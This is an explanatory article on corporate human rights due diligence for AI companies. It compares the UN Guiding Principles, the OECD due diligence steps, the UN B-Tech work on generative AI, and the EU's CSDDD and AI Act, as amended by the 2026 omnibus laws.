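# OECD due diligence for AI and its relation to the UN Guiding Principles, B-Tech and EU law

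## The UN and OECD due diligence standard and its first application to generative AI, 2011–2024

In responsible business conduct, due diligence is the continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for harm connected with its business. Four instruments set duties or expectations of this kind, or close to it, for companies that make or use artificial intelligence. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011 are voluntary, as is the guidance on responsible AI published in February 2026 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy market economies. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) and the AI Act, both from 2024, are binding EU laws. All four may apply to a large company that trains a language model and sells it in Europe. The questions are what each instrument adds to the others and how much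 of the voluntary guidance is likely to become law.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The method goes back to the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a set of 31 principles with commentaries. John Ruggie wrote them as the UN Secretary-General's special representative on the subject, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. They create no new obligations in international law, but they apply to every state and every company, regardless of size, sector, location, ownership or structure.

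The UN Guiding Principles rest on three pillars. The first is the state duty to protect, which requires governments to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including companies, through policy, legislation, regulation and the courts. A government is not automatically responsible when a company does harm, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the abuse. The second is the corporate responsibility to respect, under which companies should avoid infringing human rights and address any harm they are involved in. This responsibility applies whether or not the local government meets its own duties, and it goes beyond compliance with national law. The third is access to remedy, which means that people harmed by a company need a court or another process that can put things right.

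The Principles use "duty" for states and "responsibility" for companies. States have legal obligations under human rights law. The UN set a standard of expected conduct for companies and left liability and enforcement largely to national law.

Governments therefore have to decide how much of the standard to make compulsory. Under Principle 3, they should enforce laws that require companies to respect human rights, review those laws periodically for gaps, make sure that company law does not get in the way, issue guidance, and encourage or where appropriate require companies to report. The UN commentary calls this "a smart mix of measures – national and international, mandatory and voluntary". *Part 9* (2024), an instalment of a blog series on the Principles, argues that the common reading of this phrase as a defence of voluntary schemes "gets it wrong", because Principle 1 already calls for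 effective legislation. The UN text supports this, since enforcing laws is the first item on Principle 3's list. The voluntary standard therefore already provided for binding law, such as an EU law on due diligence.

Principles 15 to 22 deal with what a company should do. It needs a policy commitment, a due diligence process and a process for remediation, meaning ways of putting harm right (Principle 15). Top management should approve the policy and publish it, and it should show up in operating procedures, which for the UN include staff incentives, purchasing and lobbying (16). Principles 17 to 21 describe due diligence itself:

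- The company assesses its actual and potential effects on human rights before a product launch or a move into a new market, and at intervals afterwards. It draws on human rights expertise and consults the people who may suffer the effects (18).
- It gives someone responsibility and a budget, and acts on the findings (19).
- It tracks whether the response works, using indicators and feedback from inside and outside the company (20).
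- It tells the public what it has done, in formal reports where the risk of severe harm is high (21).

Under Principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should also provide for remediation or cooperate in it. The UN sums up these responsibilities by saying that companies must "know and show" that they respect human rights.

Under the commentary on Principle 17, a company may include human rights due diligence in its ordinary risk management, but only if that system covers risks to people as well as risks to the company. The commentary also states that due diligence may help a company defend itself against a legal claim, but that the company should not assume this will "automatically and fully absolve" it from liability.

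### From the UN text to the OECD's six steps

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises date from 1976. They are recommendations from governments to companies on responsible business conduct (RBC), the OECD's term for what governments expect of companies regarding people, the environment and society. When the OECD revised the Guidelines in 2011, it added a human rights chapter that closely follows the UN Principles. It also extended due diligence to subjects outside human rights, so that a company would look for pollution or bribery in the same way as it looked for forced labour.

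Governments still had to explain how a company should go about this. In 2015 the leaders of the G7 called for a common understanding of due diligence, and OECD (2018), in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct*, supplied one, written in plain language for the staff who do the work. The UN human rights office collaborated on the text. It sets out six steps:

1. Embed responsible business conduct into policies and management systems.
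2. Identify and assess adverse impacts, meaning actual or potential harm to people, the environment or society, in the company's operations, supply chains and business relationships.
3. Cease, prevent or mitigate those impacts.
4. Track implementation and results.
5. Communicate how the company addresses the impacts.
6. Provide for remediation, or cooperate in it, when appropriate.

The OECD's six steps correspond, in order, to UN Guiding Principles 16, 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22. Strictly speaking, only steps 2 to 5 are due diligence; the OECD treats the policy work (step 1) and remediation (step 6) as supporting measures. The numbering is a little misleading, because the OECD expects companies to carry out several steps at once and to use the results of one in another. The 2026 AI guidance keeps the same six steps.

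A company does most of the analysis in Step 2. It first scans its whole business for places where harm is likely and serious, judging by sector, country, product and its own record. It then examines the worst areas more closely, including, where feasible, its suppliers' own suppliers. For each harm it finds, it works out how far it is involved, and if it cannot address every harm at once, it decides which to address first. Throughout the guidance, the OECD uses "risk" to mean the likelihood of harm to someone or something outside the company, whereas managers mostly use the word for a risk to the company, such as a lawsuit or a fall in the share price.

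Little of this concerned technology. The 2018 guidance left out the Guidelines' chapters on science and technology, competition, and taxation. The science and technology chapter was in any case mainly about transferring know-how to host countries. The OECD's more detailed sector papers covered minerals, agriculture, clothing and footwear, extractive industries, and finance. A software company could apply the general method to human rights or consumer protection, but it had no OECD text on the harm that technology itself might do.

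The OECD's *Updated Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct* (2023) filled part of that gap. Chapter IX changed more than any other chapter, according to the OECD's *Recoding our understanding of responsible business conduct* (2023). The rewritten chapter covers the "development, financing, sale, licensing, trade and use of technology" and the gathering and use of data. Its first recommendation is that companies carry out risk-based due diligence on the adverse impacts of science, technology and innovation. Companies that license technology should also attach safeguards against harm, and those that collect or share data should follow recognised data governance standards, including rules against manipulating consumers.

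Another amendment, just as important for AI, concerns harm that arises from the use of a company's products and services. The *2023 update of the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises*, a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that follows companies' human rights records, lists new recommendations on such harm. Supply chain due diligence had usually focused on upstream suppliers, such as factories and mines. Much of the harm from AI occurs downstream, through what customers do with a system after the sale, and the Guidelines have covered such harm explicitly since 2023.

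### Involvement, leverage and severity

How much a company should do about a harm, and whether it owes the victims anything, depends on how it is involved. The UN and the OECD distinguish three forms of involvement.

| Form of involvement | What the company should do about the harm | Remediation |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent it | Provide for it or cooperate in it |
| It contributes to harm that another party causes | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains | Provide for it or cooperate in it |
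| The harm is directly linked to its operations, products or services through a business relationship | Seek to prevent or mitigate the harm, chiefly through leverage | Not expected, though it may take part |

An employer that builds its own hiring tool and uses it to reject applicants because of their sex causes the discrimination. A software company that sells an employer such a tool, knowing that it marks women down, contributes to the discrimination. If the seller tested the tool carefully and the employer then retrained it on biased records, the seller is probably only directly linked to the result. Contribution is the contested category. The OECD counts a contribution only if it is substantial, meaning that the company causes, facilitates or gives an incentive for another party's harmful act. A company that disputes that its contribution was substantial can move itself from the second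 row of the table to the third, where it owes no remedy.

Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of the party causing the harm. A company should use any leverage it has and, if it has none, try to build some, for instance through contract terms, commercial incentives, training for the partner, or joint action with other customers of the same supplier. If nothing works, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. The UN makes some allowance for a "crucial" relationship, one that provides something essential for which no reasonable alternative source exists. Even then, the company should be able to show that it keeps trying to reduce the harm, and it must accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences of staying. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change.

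Severity has three components, which are scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediability (how far it is beyond repair). The OECD uses severity and likelihood together to decide how thorough due diligence should be and which harms to address first. For human rights, however, severity is the predominant factor. Under Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company starts with the harms that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to undo. An unlikely failure that could kill someone can therefore take priority over a frequent one that only causes annoyance. A small company may use simpler procedures, but if it can do severe harm, it needs measures that reflect that severity. This is relevant to a young AI firm with a few dozen staff and millions of users.

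The OECD ranks risks by "significance", while UN guidance on the Principles uses the term "salience". Richard Karmel, who otherwise supported the 2018 guidance, complained to Board Agenda, a corporate governance magazine, that the OECD had introduced a new term where companies already understood the old one. His objection to the wording was fair, but the content is much the same, since both bodies define severity by scale, scope and remediability.

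### Where the OECD goes further

The UN Principles cover only human rights, while the OECD Guidelines also have chapters on disclosure, the environment, corruption, consumer interests, technology, competition and taxation. For an AI company, the Guidelines therefore cover data centres' energy and water use, deceptive design and consumer privacy, whether or not a human right is shown to be at stake. The competition chapter recommends that companies obey antitrust law, stay out of cartels and cooperate with the authorities, but the six-step guidance of 2018 does not extend to it.

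The larger difference is institutional. The Guidelines are "voluntary and not legally enforceable" for companies, but *OECD Guidelines*, a page by the civil society network OECD Watch, describes them as binding on the governments that have signed up to them. Each of these governments must set up and fund a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints about companies. The UN Principles have no such body of their own, and their commentary on access to remedy names the NCPs as one example of a state-based complaints mechanism outside the courts.

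The OECD calls a complaint a "specific instance". If it concerns more than one country, the NCPs agree on which of them will lead. The lead NCP consults the parties and makes an initial assessment of whether the issues deserve further examination. If they do, it offers its good offices, typically mediation or conciliation, which go ahead only if both sides agree. At the end it publishes a statement. If the parties have settled, the NCP discloses the terms only as far as they consent. If they have not settled, or one side refused to take part, it explains what happened and should make recommendations where relevant. It may also choose to give its view on whether the company observed the Guidelines, but only if national law and its own rules of procedure allow this. Later it may follow up on what the company has done.

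An NCP cannot fine a company or order it to pay compensation at any stage. It relies on publicity and the standing of the government behind it, so a company indifferent to both can decline to take part. Civil society groups had hoped the 2023 revision would do more about these limits. Ingrams, of the Dutch research centre SOMO, wrote in *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines sets Stronger Standards for Companies* that the update improved the standards for companies but set weak expectations for governments.

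Principle 31 of the UN text sets criteria for complaints mechanisms of this kind, including those that companies run themselves. They should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent and compatible with human rights, and the people who run them should learn from the cases. A company's own mechanism should also be based on dialogue with its intended users. The commentary adds that people must know the mechanism exists, be able to use it in their own language and at a cost they can afford, and not fear reprisals. The OECD's criteria for NCPs overlap with this list, and the 2023 procedures direct NCPs to take steps within their capacities against reprisals. Many people harmed by an AI system would not know that a mechanism exists for their complaint, because they do not know that a system played any part in the decision.

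The OECD also adopted the "smart mix" in 2023, but in more cautious terms. The preface to the Guidelines describes a mix of measures that "may include mandatory as well as voluntary approaches" as "relevant", and its design as dependent on each country's political and legal circumstances.

### B-Tech and generative AI

The UN human rights office began applying the Principles to digital technology in 2019, when it launched the B-Tech project. In 2020 and 2021, B-Tech published papers on business models, the end use of products and access to remedy in the technology sector. It next took up generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, after ChatGPT made them popular. The UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) announced three documents that November, after six months of research and consultation: a foundational paper, a taxonomy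 of human rights risks, and an overview of company practice.

Governments and companies already had many AI principles by then. In a policy brief for a UN forum, *Human rights-based principles for AI governance and business*, Roehrl (2024) quotes the foundational paper's criticism that these principles "have tended not to incorporate the due diligence expectations" of the UN and the OECD. Roehrl found the same weakness in two General Assembly resolutions on digital technology and AI, from December 2023 and March 2024, which refer to the standards but do not endorse them or adapt them to AI.

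B-Tech made three recommendations. In their work on generative AI, states and companies should focus on harm to internationally agreed human rights rather than on looser notions of ethics or trust. They should use the UN Principles to govern companies along the whole value chain. Developers of advanced foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms build products on, should carry out thorough human rights due diligence, because this would give everyone further down the chain a basis for managing risk. Due diligence by developers could plausibly give those firms information they need, since a firm that adapts another company's model has few other ways to learn about its flaws. But this does not mean the developer can foresee what thousands of customers will do, and B-Tech did not exempt those customers from responsibility.

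The value chain in these papers has the same three groups as the OECD's earlier work on AI accountability. Roehrl describes these groups in detail. The first, suppliers of AI knowledge and resources, includes content creators, data providers and annotators, digital infrastructure firms and hardware makers. The second, actors in the AI lifecycle, includes those who plan and design a system, collect and process its data, or build, test, deploy, operate and monitor it, as well as distributors of open-source software. The third, users and operators, ranges from banks and manufacturers to individuals and governments. The OECD's 2026 guidance sorts companies in much the same way.

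The taxonomy sorts real-world examples of risk by the rights of the people harmed, under ten headings drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and related instruments: freedom from physical and psychological harm; equality before the law and protection against discrimination; privacy; ownership of property; freedom of thought and belief, including religion; free speech and access to information; participation in public affairs; work and earning a living; the rights of the child; and culture, art and science. The harms Roehrl takes from the foundational paper include child sexual abuse material made with AI, the amplification of racial and ethnic stereotypes, larger disinformation campaigns, and more gender-based violence by means of technology. Stereotypes come under discrimination, disinformation under access to information and public affairs, and synthetic abuse images under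 the rights of the child, privacy and psychological harm. Developers can use the list to find risks they haven't tested for, since a developer that tests its model only for offensive language may have covered just one or two of the ten headings.

B-Tech was optimistic about what companies were already doing. Its statement of September 2023, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence* (2023), saw "a promising foundation" for generative AI in two human rights assessments on the UN model. Google had assessed its Celebrity Recognition service, and Microsoft had commissioned an assessment of its enterprise cloud and AI technologies. This evidence is thin, because Google's tool recognises famous faces and is not generative AI, while Microsoft's assessment covered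 a whole range of business products. Both do show, though, that large technology companies can carry out such an assessment when they choose to.

Their investments are a harder test, since a stake in an AI developer is a business relationship and may bring considerable leverage. By 2024, Microsoft had committed 13 billion US dollars to OpenAI, while Amazon had put four billion into Anthropic and Google two billion. In *Big Tech remains silent about applying a human rights approach*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre found that all three investors had both a human rights policy and a responsible AI policy, but did not say whether they had applied a human rights approach to these investment decisions.

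The September statement also contained B-Tech's requests to regulators, then in the middle of drafting AI laws. It wanted laws and standards that:

- take in the full range of human rights, given how many uses generative AI has;
- apply due diligence consistently, with attention to the most severe risks;
- cover the whole value chain, from upstream suppliers to downstream uses;
- combine incentives with enforcement;
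- make clear what companies must do, including notice to the people concerned and due process;
- require governments and companies alike to engage with those people;
- give easy and direct access to remedy.

This turns the smart mix into a legislative programme, and it is a fair standard for judging the two EU laws that followed in 2024. Roehrl, writing as the AI Act neared completion, reported criticism of its exemption for military and national security uses and of the lack of access to remedy for people whose rights an AI system affects.

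Some consultants and companies built on B-Tech's work voluntarily. BSR, a business network that advises companies on sustainability, turned it into instructions for AI staff with no human rights training in its *Responsible AI Practitioner Guides*. Roehrl doubted that the existing standards would be enough. AI tends to concentrate in a few firms, because those with the most data build better systems and so attract still more data. Due diligence relies on leverage, but a small company that licenses a model from one of three or four dominant suppliers can do little to change the supplier's conduct and may have no other supplier to turn to. New kinds of harm also keep appearing after systems are released. Roehrl proposed a treaty modelled on the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public rights to information, participation and access to justice in environmental decisions, so that people could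 act on their own behalf without waiting for a company to identify them in an assessment. No such treaty existed in 2025, when a United Nations report on AI procurement and deployment described the uptake of AI by states and businesses as rapid and "mainly unregulated", and existing routes to remedy as struggling to keep up.

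## EU due diligence and AI law, 2024–2026

The two EU laws of 2024 cover different parts of the programme B-Tech had proposed to regulators. The CSDDD regulates companies, requiring large ones to look for harm to people and the environment in their own business and among their suppliers. The AI Act regulates products, and its obligations depend mainly on an AI system's purpose, regardless of the size of the firm behind it. The EU amended both laws in 2026 and postponed much of what they require. As of December 2026, no company has a duty under the CSDDD yet, and the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

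### The duties in the CSDDD

The CSDDD is a directive, so it binds companies only through the laws that each member state must pass to implement it. In the amended text, EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026), the core duties in Articles 7 to 16 closely match the OECD's six steps.

| OECD step | Article | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed in policy | 7 | Adopt a due diligence policy and a code of conduct after consulting employees, and review the policy at least every 24 months |
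| 2. Identify and assess | 8, 9 | Find the areas where harm is most likely and most severe, examine them in depth, and set priorities if it cannot deal with everything at once |
| 3. Prevent, mitigate, end | 10, 11 | Take appropriate measures, such as action plans, contractual assurances from partners, changes to purchasing or design, and support for small suppliers |
| 4. Track | 15 | Check whether the measures work, at least every five years and after any significant change |
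| 5. Communicate | 16 | Publish an annual statement, unless EU sustainability reporting law already covers it |
| 6. Remediate | 12 | Put right any harm that it caused alone or jointly with others |

Article 13 requires a company to consult the people its business affects when it identifies harm, draws up action plans and decides on remediation. Article 14 requires it to run a complaints procedure and, if a complaint is well founded, to treat the harm as one it has identified and act on it. If only a business partner caused the harm, remediation is voluntary, as under the UN and OECD standards.

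The CSDDD covers fewer kinds of harm than the OECD Guidelines. An adverse impact on human rights normally means the abuse of a right listed in the annex. These rights include privacy, freedom of thought, fair and safe working conditions, the protection of children from exploitation, and equal treatment in employment. The annex also covers excessive water consumption that, for example, cuts people off from safe drinking water, which could matter for data centres. It does not list free expression, political participation or equal treatment outside employment. Abuses of those rights count only under a residual clause on other rights in the main UN treaties. The clause applies if a company is capable of abusing the right, the abuse directly impairs a legal interest that the treaties protect, and the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk. The annex plainly covers an AI hiring tool that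 marks women down, but a chatbot that misinforms voters would be much harder to bring under the directive.

National supervisory authorities will enforce the duties, with powers that no NCP has. They can open an investigation on their own initiative or after anyone submits a "substantiated concern". They can fine a company, order it to stop an infringement and provide remediation, and take interim measures where severe and irreparable harm is imminent. A complainant with a legitimate interest can ask a court or another independent body to review an authority's failure to act.

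### What Omnibus I changed

Omnibus I, published on EUR-Lex as *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), reduced the number of companies in scope and loosened several duties. The earlier dates in the table come from EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1760* (2024) and include a postponement the EU agreed in April 2025.

| | Before Omnibus I | Since Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies in scope | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
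| Non-EU companies in scope | More than €450 million turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Last resort against a partner | Suspension, or termination if the harm is severe | Suspension |
| Civil liability | EU-wide rule | National law |
| Ceiling for fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Regular check on measures | Every year | Every five years |
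| Climate transition plan | Compulsory | No requirement |
| Deadline for national laws | 26 July 2027 | 26 July 2028 |
| Start of company duties | 26 July 2028 or 2029, depending on size | 26 July 2029, with reporting for financial years from 1 January 2030 |

The table leaves out changes to the rules on finding risks. The 2024 text had companies map their operations and those of their partners. Now a company starts with a scoping exercise that identifies general areas of risk, based solely on information reasonably available to it, so it does not usually question its partners at this stage. It then examines in depth only the areas where harm looks most likely and most severe. Even there, it may ask partners for information only when necessary, and may ask those with fewer than 5,000 employees only when it cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere. According to the recitals, a company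 that took appropriate measures but still missed a harm would not face a penalty. The scoping exercise is therefore important, and it is likely to work worst where little public information exists, for instance on a small contractor that labels training data in another country.

If nothing else has worked, a company must stop entering into new contracts with the partner, or extending existing ones, in connection with the harm. It must suspend the relationship where the governing law allows this, and follow an enhanced action plan if the plan has a reasonable chance of success. As long as the plan has that chance, staying in contact with the partner cannot by itself lead to a fine or liability. The company need not suspend the relationship if it can reasonably expect this to do manifestly more harm than it would prevent. Under the recitals, even companies that rely heavily on one or a few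 suppliers are expected to suspend as a last resort when the harm is severe. On this reading, a firm that builds its products on a single supplier's model could not avoid suspension just because it depends on that supplier.

The change to civil liability may be the most serious for victims. Under the 2024 text, a company was liable throughout the EU for damage it caused by intentionally or negligently failing to prevent or end certain harms. Omnibus I deleted that rule. It also deleted the requirements that member states allow trade unions and non-governmental organisations to bring claims for victims, and that the liability rules apply even where foreign law governs the claim. The remaining provisions are mostly procedural. If national law makes the company liable, the victim has a right to full compensation, has at least five years to sue, and can ask the court to order the company to disclose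 evidence. A data worker outside the EU would often have to sue under the law of the country where the damage occurred, and might gain nothing from the new due diligence laws unless a member state chose to give its own rules priority.

### How far the chain of activities extends

The CSDDD's wording covers data labelling, although the directive does not mention it. The upstream part of the chain of activities includes anything business partners do in relation to a company's goods or services, such as "the development of the product or the service". People who label images or rate a model's answers help to develop the model, so the company that employs them is an upstream partner. That company's subcontractors are also upstream partners, because the definition of a business partner includes indirect ones. The annex refers to a living wage for employees and "an adequate living income for self-employed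 workers", so it also protects freelance annotators.

The downstream part of the chain is much shorter. It covers partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company or on its behalf, but not those who use the product. A reseller of AI software might count as a distributor, but an employer that uses the software to reject applicants does not. The downstream part also mentions only products, while the upstream part mentions goods and services, so a model that customers access over the internet may have no downstream chain at all. The chain also excludes export-controlled products once a government has authorised their export, which could exclude some surveillance technology.

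A developer can still be responsible for harm to users through its own operations. If it runs a chatbot that leaks private conversations, the limits on the downstream chain are irrelevant. A court could also conclude that a developer must deal with a flaw it built into a model, even if the harm appears only when a customer uses it. Two provisions might support this wider reading. Article 10 lists changes to "design and distribution practices" among the preventive measures, and the definition of stakeholders includes people whom a company's products and services directly affect. But the courts will probably not treat every harm from a product as part of the developer's own operations, because the narrow downstream definition would then serve little purpose.

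The CSDDD can still apply to AI through the companies that use it. A bank large enough to be in scope must examine its own hiring, including any AI tool it uses to hire. The tool's developer is then one of the bank's upstream partners, and the bank may have to seek contractual assurances from it. This applies only to very large customers and does not cover use by police forces or other public bodies, because they are not companies.

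Campaigners had wanted the CSDDD to reach further downstream. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHRRC call for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology* argued that many of technology's most severe human rights risks lie downstream, and that companies had too little incentive to act on the voluntary standards they had accepted. The letter also called on technology companies to consider "potentially nefarious end-uses" before engaging with high-risk clients. The EU did not adopt the broader downstream coverage. It left customers' use of AI largely to the AI Act, which covers particular uses rather than the whole range of human rights.

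### Which AI companies meet the size test

A company comes into scope only if it passes the thresholds in two consecutive financial years. For AI, this has uneven results:

- A non-EU technology group with more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU is in scope however few people it employs. The largest cloud, software and chip suppliers are the likeliest candidates.
- A non-EU model developer that earns most of its money elsewhere stays out until its EU turnover passes that mark, even if its worldwide turnover is many times higher.
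- A developer formed in the EU must pass both thresholds. With 3,000 employees and €2 billion of turnover it would be out of scope, although a foreign competitor with the same turnover, all of it in the EU, would be in.
- A start-up, a specialist in AI hiring tools or a labelling contractor will usually be too small. It may still receive contract terms and questions from a customer in scope.
- Large banks, insurers, retailers and manufacturers that use AI are in scope for their own operations, like any other company of their size.

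Corporate groups are assessed as a whole, so a large parent's duties cover any small developer it controls. A minority shareholder does not control the developer in this sense. But if the shareholder also builds the developer's model into its own products, the developer becomes its upstream partner. A separate test applies to franchising and licensing, with thresholds of €75 million in royalties and €275 million in turnover. The agreement must also create a common identity, a common business concept and uniform business methods, which an ordinary software licence does not do.

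The thresholds therefore exclude small AI firms that can do severe harm, although the UN Guiding Principles cover these firms. Under Article 36, the European Commission must consider by July 2031 whether to return to the old thresholds, whether to cover high-risk sectors separately, and whether to revise the definition of "chain of activities".

### The AI Act as product-safety law

The AI Act regulates AI in the way the EU already regulated toys and medical devices. A product must meet set requirements before anyone sells it, and public authorities monitor the market afterwards. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, defines a conformity assessment as the process of showing whether a high-risk system meets the requirements, and the CE marking as the provider's indication that it does. The Act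 applies to providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and to foreign providers and deployers whose systems' output is used in the EU. It exempts systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The Act bans some practices and imposes most of its duties on high-risk systems. Some of these systems are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. The others serve purposes listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit scoring, border control and law enforcement.

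The AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems duties that resemble due diligence for a single product. Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and test the result. Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, incident reporting and staff responsibility. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. The duties on foreseeable misuse and monitoring after sale extend the provider's responsibility to the customer's use of the system, which the CSDDD barely covers. The AI Act's rules on training data cover its quality but not the pay and working conditions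 of the people who label it.

Deployers of high-risk AI systems have lighter duties than providers. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to human oversight, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Employers must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace. Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, but only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer outside these groups does not need an assessment to screen job applicants with AI. The assessment describes how the organisation will use the system, who may be harmed and how, and what the organisation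 will do if harm occurs.

Article 55 of the AI Act places separate obligations on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. These obligations are close to what B-Tech recommended for such developers, but they cover only large-scale risks.

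The AI Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, EUR-Lex, 2026) provides in Article 25 that if another company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give that company technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider can easily avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

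Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended law, mentions two rights for people affected by an AI system. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority takes the complaint into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision or to compensation. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on an AI system's output. The right covers most Annex III systems and applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could help people who know that a system was involved bring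 a claim under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

The AI Act's fines can exceed those under the CSDDD. Eduverse lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

### What applies now and what the AI Omnibus postponed

The EU is introducing the Act in stages, and the AI Omnibus changed the later ones:

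- The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the duties of general-purpose model makers since 2 August 2025.
- Transparency duties under Article 50, for example to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. Providers whose content generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.
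- The rules for Annex III high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.
- The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The postponed rules include Articles 9, 17, 26 and 27. The rights in Articles 85 and 86 are in a different chapter, which applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026. But the right to an explanation depends on a high-risk classification whose rules do not yet apply, so a deployer could argue that it owes no explanation before December 2027. A further exemption will last longer. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly.

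The AI Omnibus loosened parts of the Act, but it also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to generate such material, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus also gives more enforcement work to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists this among the eight most important changes. With some exceptions, the Office now has exclusive authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Companies now only have to "support" their staff's AI literacy, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

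### The arguments over the amendments

The case for Omnibus I was mostly about cost. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026) aims to simplify the rules "to boost EU competitiveness". The recitals cite a report on the EU's competitiveness that called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden". They also state that the largest companies have the most resources and the most influence over their value chains, and that smaller firms need protection from the questions large customers pass down.

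That last point is the most convincing, since a supplier with 50 customers in scope might have to fill in 50 questionnaires. But the limits on requests for information address this directly, and would have done so without higher thresholds. The argument for removing the common liability rule is weaker. The recitals justify the removal as leaving more to member states, but the same directive harmonises the ceiling for fines and more of the core duties to avoid differences between them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre objected that the 2024 text was already a compromise after long negotiations, and that a common liability rule gave clarity to companies as well as victims. A company operating in several member states may now face different liability rules in each.

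The AI Omnibus had a more practical justification. According to its recitals, the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and assessment procedures. Without the standards, providers would have had to guess what counted as an adequate risk management system and might have had to rebuild theirs later. This is a good reason to delay Articles 9 and 17. It is a weaker reason to delay deployers' duties, because an employer can put a trained person in charge of a hiring tool, and a public body can ask whom a benefits system might harm, without a technical standard. Deployers do need the provider's instructions, but that would justify a shorter delay for at least some of their duties.

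The Omnibus also lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The EU's data protection bodies wanted tighter limits, and the European Parliament proposed stricter conditions in line with their opinion, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq. The final text partly meets these demands by allowing such processing only where it is "strictly necessary" and under six conditions. Two of these are that other data would not be enough and that the company deletes the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

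## The OECD's AI guidance of February 2026 compared with the UN and EU instruments

On 19 February 2026, a week before the EU published Omnibus I, the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It applies the six steps from the OECD's 2018 due diligence guidance to companies that supply, build, sell or use AI. The guidance is voluntary, but it covers more of the value chain than either EU law, from the labelling of training data to customers' use of the finished system.

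### Origins and scope

The OECD was laying the groundwork by November 2022, when two of its working parties discussed a draft paper on responsible business conduct in AI. In May 2024, ministers revised the OECD's AI Principles, a short list of standards for trustworthy AI, and asked for further practical guidance on applying them. Two OECD committees, one for digital policy and one for investment, oversaw the drafting. According to the OECD foreword, they drew on an expert group of over 100 people from governments, companies, workers' organisations and civil society. All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance, according to an OECD article on the launch. The EU therefore supported this text in the same weeks that it narrowed its own directive.

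The guidance sorts companies into much the same three groups as B-Tech's papers: suppliers of inputs such as data and computing power, developers and operators of AI systems, and users in any sector. Investors count as suppliers, because they provide capital, and companies that adapt another firm's model can count as developers. A company can belong to more than one group. Most of the practical examples concern developers and operators. The OECD expects users to weigh the risks of AI against the other risks in their business, so a clothing retailer with a harmless inventory-forecasting tool may reasonably concentrate on factory conditions.

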